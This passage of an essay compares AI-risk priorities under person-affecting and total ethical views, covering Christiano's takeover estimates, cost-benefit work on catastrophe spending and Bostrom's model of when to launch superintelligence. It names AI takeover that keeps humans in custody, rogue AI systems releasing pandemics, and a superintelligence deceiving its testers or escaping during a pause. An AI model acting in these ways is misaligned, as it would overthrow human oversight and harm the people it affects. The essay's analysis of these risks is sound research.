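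Another early attempt, *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023), found an even larger gap between control and extinction. It estimated what superhuman AI might do from comparisons with earlier developments, such as the effect of human intelligence on other species and the growth of corporations. The average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from about 0.03 to 4 percent, depending on how the comparisons were combined. The average estimates for AI control of the resources that people now hold were about 16 to 26 percent. These comparisons are crude, but they suggest that powerful newcomers take control of resources more often than they wipe out the previous owners.

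### Christiano's estimates

In 2023, Paul Christiano, who then led the Alignment Research Center, published separate probabilities for several bad outcomes, partly because people kept confusing the chance of dying with the chance of a bad future. His figures cover the first ten years after people build AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, except for some that have no deadline.

| Cause | Humanity irreversibly ruins its future | Most people die |
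|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22 percent | 11 percent |
| War, terrorism or other causes that don't involve a takeover | 9 percent | 9 percent |
| Other irreversible mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments | 15 percent | 0 percent |
| Total | 46 percent | 20 percent |

On an early-death definition, Christiano's risk estimate falls from 46 to 20 percent. Half of the takeover risk no longer counts, because he thinks AI systems may well take control without killing most people. None of the 15 percent for other mistakes counts, since that category includes only mistakes that most people survive. Christiano thought the probability that more than half of humanity would die was close to the expected share killed, so the choice between these two measures makes little difference to his estimate, unlike Greenblatt's.

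A lost-welfare definition would include some of this risk again. A permanent dystopia might be miserable for the people already living in it, and one of the mistakes Christiano had in mind was humanity driving itself crazy. But an unwise commitment about how to use distant galaxies might not affect anyone alive today. His figures don't show how the 15 percent divides among the kinds of mistake, or how well people would live after a takeover that spared them, although one reader who gave similar estimates thought many people would have fairly reasonable lives in about half of takeovers.

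Christiano warned that his numbers changed from day to day and that people should treat them as having only "0.5 significant figures". His estimates are too rough for the difference between 20 and 25 percent to matter, but the gap between 20 and 46 percent is harder to dismiss as noise because he gave both answers at the same time.

Similarly, a reader of Greenblatt's notes thought it fairly likely that vastly fewer people would live and thrive over the next several centuries than otherwise would have, but much less likely that everyone would die suddenly within the next hundred years.

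### Catastrophes that enter the count

Most of the changes described so far remove outcomes from the total, but a person-affecting definition also adds some. Two earlier examples are a plague that kills 95 percent of people before civilisation fully recovers, and Torres's uploaded extremist, whose copies kill everyone and then flourish.

Christiano put the chance that most people die from causes other than AI takeover, such as war or terrorism, at 9 percent. He assumed for simplicity that humanity would also lose its future in all of these cases. If civilisation instead fully recovered in half of them, the risk of a ruined future would fall from 46 to 41.5 percent, but the risk that most people die would still be 20 percent.

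A disaster might also kill too few people to meet a definition based on "most". In the discussion of his notes, Greenblatt estimated that a large nuclear war would probably kill less than 25 percent of humanity, which could still mean almost two billion deaths. If an AI started such a war and people then regained control and rebuilt, it would not count as a catastrophe under any definition that requires more than half of existing people to die or lose most of their welfare. Using the expected share of people killed avoids this problem. A 5 percent chance of a disaster that kills a quarter of humanity adds 1.25 percentage points to that share, or 100 million expected deaths, whether or not civilisation recovers.

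Carlsmith's steps allow for many disasters of this kind. He gives a 13.5 percent chance that AI systems do more than $1 trillion of damage by seeking power, and a 60 percent chance that the problem then stops short of permanent disempowerment. This implies about an 8 percent chance of such a failure, which is higher than his original estimate for existential catastrophe. Many of these failures might be mainly financial, but some might kill millions of people before anyone brought the systems under control. For comparison with the $1 trillion threshold, an estimate that Carlsmith cites puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States alone at about $16 trillion.

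Failed takeovers could also kill large numbers of people. Greenblatt thinks that if there were many rogue AI systems, at least one would be more likely to stand to gain from killing many people, for example by releasing a pandemic, even if it never took control. He adds that some measures could reduce these deaths without preventing an eventual takeover. For someone concerned only with humanity's long-term potential, such measures might achieve very little, but if they prevented a pandemic that would have killed a billion people, they would be among the most valuable things anyone could do for people now alive.

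## Would reducing AI risk still be a priority on a person-affecting view?

Measures that protect existing people from AI compete for money with malaria nets, cancer research and road safety. A person-affecting theorist therefore has to decide whether AI risk deserves large spending. If it does, they also have to decide which AI outcomes to prioritize preventing, because the outcomes that are worst for existing people aren't always the ones that destroy the most potential.

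### How much is one percentage point worth?

Suppose a project lowers the probability that AI kills everyone by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, it saves 80 million of them in expectation. If we count future people, using Bostrom's cautious estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, it saves 10¹⁴ lives, about a million times as many. If we count years of life instead, the ratio rises to about three million, because existing people have around 40 years left and Bostrom assumes each future person lives 100.

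The project loses nearly all of its value when we stop counting possible people. But whether to pay for it depends on what else the money could do, and very few projects save 80 million people.

### What would a government pay?

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use the method that American agencies apply to road safety and pollution rules. The agencies put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, using evidence such as what people pay for smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs.

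Shulman and Thornley consider a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. It includes prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a disaster that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

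The world will have fewer than nine billion people during that time, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points. This saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then discount this by 7 percent a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About 80 percent of that, or $517 billion, is the benefit to Americans already alive. With assumptions they consider more reasonable, including a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the total benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

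The weakest part of the argument is the size of the risk reduction, which is their own judgement. On the cautious assumptions, if the package lowered the risk by less than about 0.08 percentage points, it would cost more than it was worth to living Americans.

Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and at most $10 billion would go to AI. By the same arithmetic, the AI work would justify its own cost if it lowered the risk of a disaster on this scale by about 0.002 percentage points, or 1 in 50,000. That is a very low bar for anyone who thinks the risk is at least 1 percent and that safety research helps at all.

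Shulman and Thornley's estimate of the overall risk mixes two definitions of catastrophe. They treat Ord's 10 percent for AI as the chance that AI kills at least five billion people, although Ord's figure includes futures in which people survive under AI control. If those futures made up half of Ord's figure, the combined risk from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war over the next decade would fall from 1.85 percent to about 1.3 percent. The package would still be worth funding if it reduced the risk by the same 0.1 percentage points, but it would have to remove a larger share of the total to do so.

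### How much of the economy?

The Stanford economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, recommends far larger sums. He begins with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. If an American life is worth $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per capita.

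In Jones's main scenario, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone ten years from now, and money can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The scenario gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years. He then changes one assumption at a time.

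| Assumption | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Main scenario | 15.8 percent |
| The extinction risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3 percent |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 percent |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the avoidable risk | 7.2 percent |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9 percent |
| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5 percent |

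He also ran ten million simulations with different combinations of assumptions, counting only people now alive. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In about two-thirds of the simulations it was best to spend at least 1 percent, and in a third it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

These percentages look too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. In the main scenario, this spending lowers the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the paper appears to compare the benefits of ten years of spending with the cost of one. If we count all ten years of costs and change nothing else, the best policy in the main scenario is to spend nothing. Spending becomes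 worthwhile at an extinction risk of about 2.4 percent, and 15.8 percent of GDP is the right amount for a risk of 10 percent.

This is consistent with Shulman and Thornley, because they are much more optimistic about how much risk money can remove. Jones assumes that spending a year of American GDP, about $28 trillion, would remove 0.25 percentage points of risk. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to remove 0.1 points, nearly 30 times as much per dollar. Their package consists of the cheapest and most promising measures, which may explain part of the difference, but nobody has measured how much extinction risk any programme removes.

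I think the case for spending tens of billions of dollars on AI risk is strong even if only existing people count. The case for spending several percent of GDP depends on a risk well above 1 percent. Some forecasters think the risk is that high. Shlegeris's and Greenblatt's estimates together imply that AI takeover will kill 17.5 percent of people in expectation.

### Would an impersonal view spend much more?

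Shulman and Thornley argue that a government following ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that regarded the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad. Both would fund the best measures against AI and pandemics, which would leave less risk for other measures to reduce. Preventing a catastrophe could therefore be worth a million times more to the second government without justifying a million times more spending.

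For example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered disease starts to spread and, if it does, a 10 percent chance that it causes an existential catastrophe. The overall risk is then 1 percent. A programme that halves either chance reduces the overall risk by half a percentage point, but by only a quarter of a point if the other chance has already been halved.

Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, similarly note that the standard argument for longtermism might justify moving less than 2 percent of world GDP to work on existential risk. After that, the best remaining projects might do no more good than ordinary ways of helping people now. The two views would diverge sharply only if useful projects remained after governments had paid for everything existing people would want. Shulman and Thornley think a strongly longtermist government would then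 impose sacrifices voters would never accept, such as cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies.

### What could a donor buy instead?

Private donors face a harder test than governments, because they can save lives abroad for far less than $7 million. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, puts the cost of the best global health programmes at about $100 per year of life saved.

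Suppose donors could remove one-hundredth of each year's extinction risk from AI by spending $1 billion that year. If the risk is 0.01 percent a year, or about 1 percent a century, they would save 8,000 lives in expectation, or 320,000 years of life. Each year of life would cost about $3,100. This is good value by the standards of healthcare in rich countries, but about 30 times as expensive as the best global health work. If the risk is about 0.3 percent a year, the two cost the same per year of life. At 1 percent a year, AI work saves about three times as many years of life per dollar.

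A donor who cares only about existing people could therefore reasonably choose either, depending on how dangerous they think AI is and how much good they think the money would do. The choice is much easier if we count Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, because even at the lowest of these risks, $1 billion would save ten billion of them, at ten cents each.

### Are the impersonal numbers too high?

Thorstad argues that calculations like this one greatly exaggerate the value of reducing existential risk. He accepts the total view for the sake of argument and questions the numbers.

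Bostrom's estimate is for a humanity that lasts a billion years, or ten million centuries. Surviving this century doesn't guarantee that, because people will face new dangers in every later century. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep the risk of extinction to about two in a million per century. Ord puts this century's existential risk at about 1 in 6.

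The table keeps Bostrom's other assumptions and adds a constant risk of extinction in every later century.

| Risk in each later century | Expected future lives if humanity survives this century | Future lives saved by a one-point reduction in this century's risk |
|---|---|---|
| None for a billion years | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁴ |
| 0.1 percent | 10¹² | 10 billion |
| 1 percent | 10¹¹ | 1 billion |
| 20 percent | 4 billion | 40 million |

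In the last row, the project saves twice as many existing people as future ones. The million-fold gap has disappeared because a civilisation that faces a 20 percent risk every century will probably die out soon anyway. Expecting high risk in later centuries therefore weakens the impersonal case for preventing extinction in this one.

People who defend the astronomical numbers can reply that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Philosophers call this the time of perils hypothesis. If they expect well-designed AI to bring about this fall, their case for the astronomical numbers depends on a forecast about AI as well as on a theory of value.

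Thorstad also questions whether the future population will be so large. He cites a projection by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if women have an average of about 1.66 children each. If the number is 30 billion, a one-percentage-point reduction in extinction risk would save 300 million future people, less than four times the number of existing people it would save. But a trend in birth rates may not last for centuries, and Thorstad leaves digital minds out of this part of his argument.

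He treats every existential catastrophe as extinction, but the lower numbers can also make custodial survival better than freedom on the total view. A free civilisation that faces a 20 percent risk of extinction every century can expect about four billion future lives, while the comfortable custody in the earlier example contained 10¹⁴. If the AI could keep people safe for a billion years, custody would be about 25,000 times better. So people who use the total view to put comfortable custody in the same category as extinction also have to assume that a free humanity would be fairly safe.

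### Does only extinction have permanent effects?

Another argument for prioritizing extinction prevention is that humanity can recover from any other catastrophe. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) accept that future lives count equally but doubt that the population would always recover.

They imagine governments that care only about people now alive and divide their spending among different risks as well as possible. The last dollar spent on each risk then does the same amount of good for the present population. A philanthropist who also cares about future people should look for risks with a high value of this ratio:

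share of all present and future lives lost ÷ share of present lives lost

For extinction, both shares are 100 percent, so the ratio is 1. If the population always recovers from smaller disasters, their ratios are all below 1, so extinction deserves priority.

Whether the population recovers depends on how many children the survivors have. In Thomas Malthus's theory, the population grows until natural resources run short, so it returns to its old level after a disaster. But if people choose their family size mainly by social norms, a disaster that kills half of humanity leaves every later generation half as large as it would have been, and the ratio is 1. In the Barro–Becker model, which many economists use to study modern birth rates, a disaster can have a larger effect in the long run than at first. This is partly because workers become scarce and wages rise, which makes it more expensive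 to take time off to raise children.

A war that killed half of the world's people and destroyed half of its factories and farmland would leave each survivor with about as much capital and land as before. In standard economic models, the survivors would then have no reason to have larger families, so the population loss would be permanent.

In the earlier example of a plague that killed 95 percent of people, we assumed a full recovery. If the population instead stayed 95 percent smaller, the plague would destroy about 95 percent of the future's value, the same share as when we count only existing people. On both views, preventing the plague would then be nearly as important as preventing extinction.

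Alexandrie and Eden don't show that money spent on smaller disasters would do more good. Their comparison assumes that governments have already divided their spending sensibly, whereas Shulman and Thornley think the United States is seriously underspending on catastrophes. If governments have neglected AI in particular, work on AI may be good value for money whatever its ratio. The models also describe families deciding how many children to have, so they would hardly apply to a world where an AI limited births.

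### Which AI outcomes become more important?

The next table compares four projects that cost the same, each of which lowers the probability of one outcome by one percentage point. We again assume that people would otherwise live for another 40 years and that both kinds of custody hold 10 million people at a time for a billion years.

| Outcome the project makes less likely | What it saves if only existing people count | What it adds if bad future lives count too | What it adds if all future lives count |
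|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | 80 million people | Nothing | About 10¹⁴ good lives |
| An AI-designed disease kills a quarter of humanity, and civilisation recovers | 20 million people | Nothing | Very little |
| Comfortable custody | Nothing | Nothing | About 10¹⁴ good lives |
| Miserable custody | The welfare of 80 million people | Prevents 10¹² bad lives | Prevents 10¹² bad lives and adds about 10¹⁴ good ones |

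The two views rank the second and third rows differently. Someone who counts all future lives should much prefer to prevent comfortable custody, while someone who counts only existing people should prefer to prevent the disease. The second person could also put preventing custody first if custody deprived people of centuries of life, or if people valued their freedom highly enough.

This affects how to prepare for a takeover. One project might halve the chance of a takeover, while another might halve only the number of deaths if one happened, perhaps through better defences against engineered diseases. If we count only existing people and assume normal lifespans, Shlegeris's and Greenblatt's estimates imply that each project would save 8.75 percent of humanity, or 700 million people. But if the survivors go into comfortable custody either way, the second project does almost nothing for humanity's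 potential.

A person-affecting view also narrows the gap between AI and other risks. Ord puts the existential risk from AI this century at 10 percent and the risk from nuclear war at 0.1 percent, a ratio of 100 to 1. But he puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5 percent, and Shulman and Thornley expect such a war to kill billions. If we count disasters that kill billions, the ratio falls to 2 to 1. It would fall to 1 to 1 if half of Ord's figure for AI came from futures without mass deaths.

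### Lasting misery

Preventing a future in which AI keeps people in miserable captivity remains extremely important on a person-affecting view that counts bad future lives. Pummer (2024) defends such a view in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*. He thinks the suffering in a possible life gives us a moral reason not to create it, but its happiness never requires us to create it.

Views like this face a difficulty because any long future will probably contain some terrible lives. If one in a thousand of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives were worse than never existing, there would be 10¹³ such lives, more than a thousand for every person now alive. A theory that counted these bad lives but ignored the good ones could imply that painless extinction would be better than survival. Pummer may avoid this result, because on his view the happiness in a possible life can make creating that life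 permissible, though not required.

Greaves and MacAskill argue more broadly in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that guiding superintelligent AI can matter even to someone who sees no value in adding people. The problem is that mostly different people would be born in the better future. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen questions on this basis whether we would be obliged to bring that future about, even if it is better.

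The problem is weakest as an objection to preventing misery, because a life can be bad for the person living it, whoever that person is. It is a much stronger objection to projects that would turn good future lives into excellent ones.

### A vast future

Settling other star systems loses most of its importance on a person-affecting view, since nearly all of the people who would live there don't exist yet. So do refuges where a few survivors could wait out a catastrophe and then rebuild civilisation. A refuge might save humanity's entire long-term potential while saving only a few thousand people alive today. Shulman and Thornley think governments should still pay for refuges if voters want to help future generations. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 each per year, that would provide $1.65 billion annually.

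*Person affecting views may be dominated* (2019) describes several ways a vast future could still matter on a person-affecting view. Existing people might live for an extremely long time, as in the earlier calculation with 1,400-year lives. People might also copy their minds, and if each copy counts as a continuation of the original person, today's population could grow without limit. Or there may be long-lived aliens so far away that we can't affect which of them are born before our influence reaches them. Some person-affecting views would count these aliens because they would exist whatever we did, and a civilisation that began on Earth might eventually help or harm enormous numbers of them.

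Each of these possibilities could outweigh everything else in an expected-value calculation, even at a low probability, but they don't all support the same priorities. An AI that took over and treated aliens well would do as much for them as a human civilisation that treated them equally well, so concern for aliens is a reason to keep humans in charge only if we expect humans to treat them better than an AI would.

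## Does a person-affecting standard favour building superintelligence sooner?

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. If companies and governments waited longer before building it, researchers would have more time to learn how to control it, but people would meanwhile go on dying of diseases it might have cured. These deaths count very differently under the total view and a person-affecting view, so the two views can lead to opposite conclusions about how soon to build it.

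### The price of delay

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how much is lost, on the total view, by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, more than 10¹³ potential lives would be lost for every second of delay. If minds ran on computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second. Losses this large seem to be an overwhelming reason to settle space sooner.

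Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, that on the total view safety should take priority over speed whenever the two conflict. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now would probably change the date of settlement by only years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, a 1 percent chance of having it is worth as much as 10 million years of it. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

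If no one alive today will live to see other star systems settled, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. Bostrom thought this loss was comparable to those from poverty, hunger and disease, so existential risk would be a very important problem but wouldn't outweigh all others. However, he thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of radical life extension within our lifetimes below about 1 percent. If people could then live for billions of years with much greater mental powers, even a 1 percent chance might be worth an enormous amount to them. He allowed that the benefits might level off, since Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than people with far less money.

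On this view, humanity has to survive and existing people have to live long enough to benefit. They therefore have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. The 2003 paper didn't say how the two risks compare.

### Where the 97 percent comes from

Bostrom quantified this choice in his 2026 working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". A patient with severe heart disease might accept a substantial risk of dying during the operation in return for many more years of life. Bostrom rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette because a person who refuses to play is safe.

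Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left, a figure he gets by rounding the difference between the world's life expectancy at birth (about 73) and its median age (a little over 30).

Bostrom estimates a life expectancy of 1,400 years with superintelligence by assuming a constant yearly risk of death equal to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. Life expectancy at a constant risk is one divided by that risk, and 1 ÷ 0.0007 is roughly 1,400. He considers the estimate conservative because superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill young people now.

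If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true when x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. The general version is:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ afterwards. People can expect q₀/m₀ quality-adjusted years of life without superintelligence and q₁/m₁ if the launch succeeds. The fraction in the formula is the ratio of these amounts.

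| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Highest acceptable risk if life is as good as now | If life is twice as good | If life is ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1 percent | 98.6 percent | 99.7 percent |
| 60 years | 33.3 percent | 66.7 percent | 93.3 percent |

The second row shows how much the result depends on radical life extension. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life and didn't make life any better, a risk above one in three would be too high.

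The highest acceptable risk also depends on how long people would live without superintelligence. One reader of Bostrom's paper online complained that he gives no probability for biologists defeating ageing on their own in the next few decades. If there were a one-in-four chance that ordinary medicine would give people 1,400 years, they could expect 380 years on average without superintelligence, and the highest acceptable risk would fall to 73 percent. Bostrom agreed with commenters that better longevity medicine or wider use of cryonics would be a good reason to wait longer, but he pointed out that progress on ageing has been slow and that very few people sign up for cryonics.

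Another reader objected that death isn't the worst possible result. People who controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The medicine that could give people 1,400 good years could presumably also give them 1,400 terrible ones. If a failed launch led to 1,400 years, each as bad as an ordinary year is good, the highest acceptable risk of failure would be 49 percent, which is still high but half of what the simple model gives.

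### How long should people wait?

A third option, besides launching now and never launching, is to wait while researchers make the technology safer, so Bostrom goes on to calculate the best launch date.

Suppose launching today would have a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. But in the model, 2.5 percent of people die each year, and each of them misses an 80 percent chance of a very long life. That loss is also about 2 percentage points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the best delay is only eight months.

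Bostrom's solution implies a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to:

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The rate r measures how fast safety work reduces the risk. If a tenth of the remaining risk disappears each year, r is 0.105 and P is 18.6 percent. A higher starting risk means a longer wait, but the risk people should accept at the end is still 18.6 percent. They should wait 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50 percent and 15.5 years if it starts at 95 percent.

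Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. With a starting risk of 50 percent, it is best to launch immediately if only 1 percent of the risk disappears each year, because too many people would die before the risk fell enough to justify waiting. The best wait is 3.9 years if half of the risk disappears each year, and 1.7 years if 90 percent does.

Bostrom then changes how he values years of life. The table gives the best delay when safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

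| How years of life count | Starting risk 5 percent | 20 percent | 50 percent | 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Each year counts 3 percent less than the one before | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| As above, and life after the launch is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| As above, and extra years add less value the more of them a person has | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

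Discounting later years makes people more cautious because most of the benefit of a 1,400-year life lies far in the future. It has a larger effect on the choice between launching now and never launching, where a discount rate of 3 percent a year lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97 percent to about 44 percent. But when life after the launch is much better than life now, discounting can be a reason to hurry, since people would rather have the better years soon.

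The last row reflects people's common caution about risk. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom bases the degree of caution on studies in health economics, and it is fairly mild. In the simplest model without discounting, it would lower the highest acceptable risk only from 97 to about 93 percent.

The model also exaggerates how many people would die during a short wait. A constant risk of 2.5 percent a year gives people an average of 40 more years of life, but it implies that 200 million of today's eight billion people will die in the next year. Bostrom's figure is 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.8 percent of the population. The actual death rate is low now and will rise as today's population ages.

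If it stayed at 0.8 percent, the best delay in the example with a 20 percent starting risk would be about 11 years instead of eight months. An ageing population would shorten that delay somewhat, and a serious danger of war or pandemics during the wait would shorten it further. But the 2.5 percent isn't based on any estimate of those dangers. A person-affecting view therefore gives much weaker support for an immediate launch than the eight-month figure suggests.

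### Fast development, then a pause

Bostrom sums up his conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks people should develop the technology quickly, then pause briefly before they deploy it widely. He favours this order because researchers would learn much more about safety once they could study the actual system, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work.

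In one of his examples, the technology is five years away, and safety researchers remove 5 percent of the remaining risk each year until then. Once the system exists, they remove risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months and 25 percent a year for the next year. The rate then falls to 5 percent a year for five years, and to 2 percent after that. If launching today would carry a 20 percent risk, the best pause once the system exists is about nine months.

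If people could also speed up development, the best plan in this example would be to skip the five years and pause for about 16 months. The launch would then come four and a half years earlier, with a risk of 10.4 percent instead of 9.4 percent. Hundreds of millions of people would die over four and a half years even at the real death rate, so accepting the extra risk to launch earlier looks attractive if only existing people count.

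This result depends heavily on the assumed rates of progress. At those rates, four months of work on the finished system remove 30 percent of the risk, while five years of earlier work remove only 23 percent. Bostrom gives plausible reasons for expecting a burst of progress, but the rates are illustrative, not measured. The model also assumes that all of the AI's danger comes at launch, although a superintelligent system might deceive its testers or escape during the pause.

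In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is. The risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, and researchers run tests that a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In the example above, testing raises the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. In another example, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years because people can launch early when the results are good, although the average risk rises slightly. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

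Nobody controls the date of superintelligence the way these calculations assume, and Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Developers might move their work to secret or military projects. Hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance more suddenly afterwards. A temporary ban might become permanent.

He is least worried about a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because this ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thought any such lead was only a few months long. An international ban could last longer and prevent work from moving abroad, but enforcing it might require a dangerous concentration of power. He concludes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

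### Old and young

An average can hide serious conflicts between people. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Applied to each person separately, Bostrom's method gives a best delay of about four months for someone who expects to live ten more years and almost 13 years for someone who expects to live 60 more. People who are ill, poor or miserable also have more reason to hurry than people who are healthy and content, because they have less to lose.

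Many people think that benefits matter more when they go to people who are badly off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick are badly off and can't wait. People in poor countries also have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

Bostrom argues against giving the young priority merely because they have had less life so far. He considers a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with the same genetic disease. Both will die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it just because he has lived for less time.

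A more serious challenge is the view that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life, and that further years add little. On this view, the young have a great deal to lose from a failed launch and the old have little to gain from a successful one, so the best delay is much longer. Bostrom suspects that this view appeals to people because old age now brings illness, loneliness and a loss of independence, which superintelligence might prevent. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value the time they have left, but much weaker evidence that a 30-year-old should risk an ordinary lifespan for a chance of another thousand years.

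### Consent and concern for the future

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom counts people's welfare but mostly ignores what they want. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He says no one should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he finds it shocking that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent.

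Jan Kulveit made a similar complaint in the online discussion of the paper, arguing that the comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's own wishes. Bostrom replied that patients normally make the final decision about surgery but still benefit from knowing the risks and benefits. He was analysing the consequences of different choices, and his analysis didn't depend on who should make them. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation. But a patient accepts the risks of surgery only for herself, whereas a launch would impose its risks on everyone, including people who would have preferred to wait another 13 years.

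Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of leaving himself an easy way out, because if critics call the advice reckless, he can say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom did say this to Kulveit, adding that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance as the whole truth about ethics, but that it may be one component of "a more plausible complex view". He compared it to a group of members in a "moral parliament", in which each moral theory has some influence on a decision. He had planned a second analysis of which date would minimise existential risk, but left it out because the paper was already long.

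Kulveit also pointed out that people want their children to be happy and don't want the world to end. Bostrom agrees that grandparents may prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but says younger people may prefer an earlier one for their parents' sake. He expects the two effects to roughly cancel out. This reply doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue, which he said belonged in the analysis he had left out.

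Oliver Habryka, whose organisation runs LessWrong, thought this omission was decisive. He argued that existing people care about the future of humanity, so a calculation that leaves out that concern misrepresents their interests. He added that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. If they had lost, nobody alive today would exist, and on a strict person-affecting view this would not have been a loss for us.

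Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on current citizens than on future generations, so the person-affecting stance describes their behaviour better than an impersonal one. Another commenter cited a survey in which people didn't regard extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. Both points suggest that most people give the distant future much less weight than the total view does, but not that they give it no weight at all.

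Giving even a small weight to future generations can greatly lengthen the best delay. One reader repeated the calculation for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. These people could still expect about 1,000 years of life, and the risk at launch would have fallen to about 6 percent. The launch moved back by at least four years in every case in Bostrom's main table. The reader also found a misprint in that table, which lists a delay of 14.3 years instead of 31.4 for a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year.

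On the total view, the best delay in the same example is far longer, because each year of delay loses about one billionth of a billion-year future. If safety work kept removing a tenth of the remaining risk each year and nothing else threatened humanity, the best delay would be about 160 years. If humanity also faced a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year from other causes, and superintelligence would remove that danger, the best delay would fall to about 29 years. So even people who care mainly about the distant future may have a reason not to wait as long as possible.

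### Killing 97 percent of people

Bostrom writes in a footnote that the risk in his formula could also stand for the share of humanity that dies when superintelligence arrives. One critic noticed that, on this reading, killing 97 percent of people would be an improvement in the simplest model if it gave each survivor another 1,400 years. The 240 million survivors would have 336 billion years of life between them. Without the killing, eight billion people with 40 years each would have 320 billion.

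The critic went further, arguing that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should consider the killing better than a 97 percent chance of extinction. Both have the same effect on the expected lifespan of people alive today, but survivors of the killing could have children and rebuild civilisation. So if the killing is monstrous, it is hard to see how the gamble could be acceptable.

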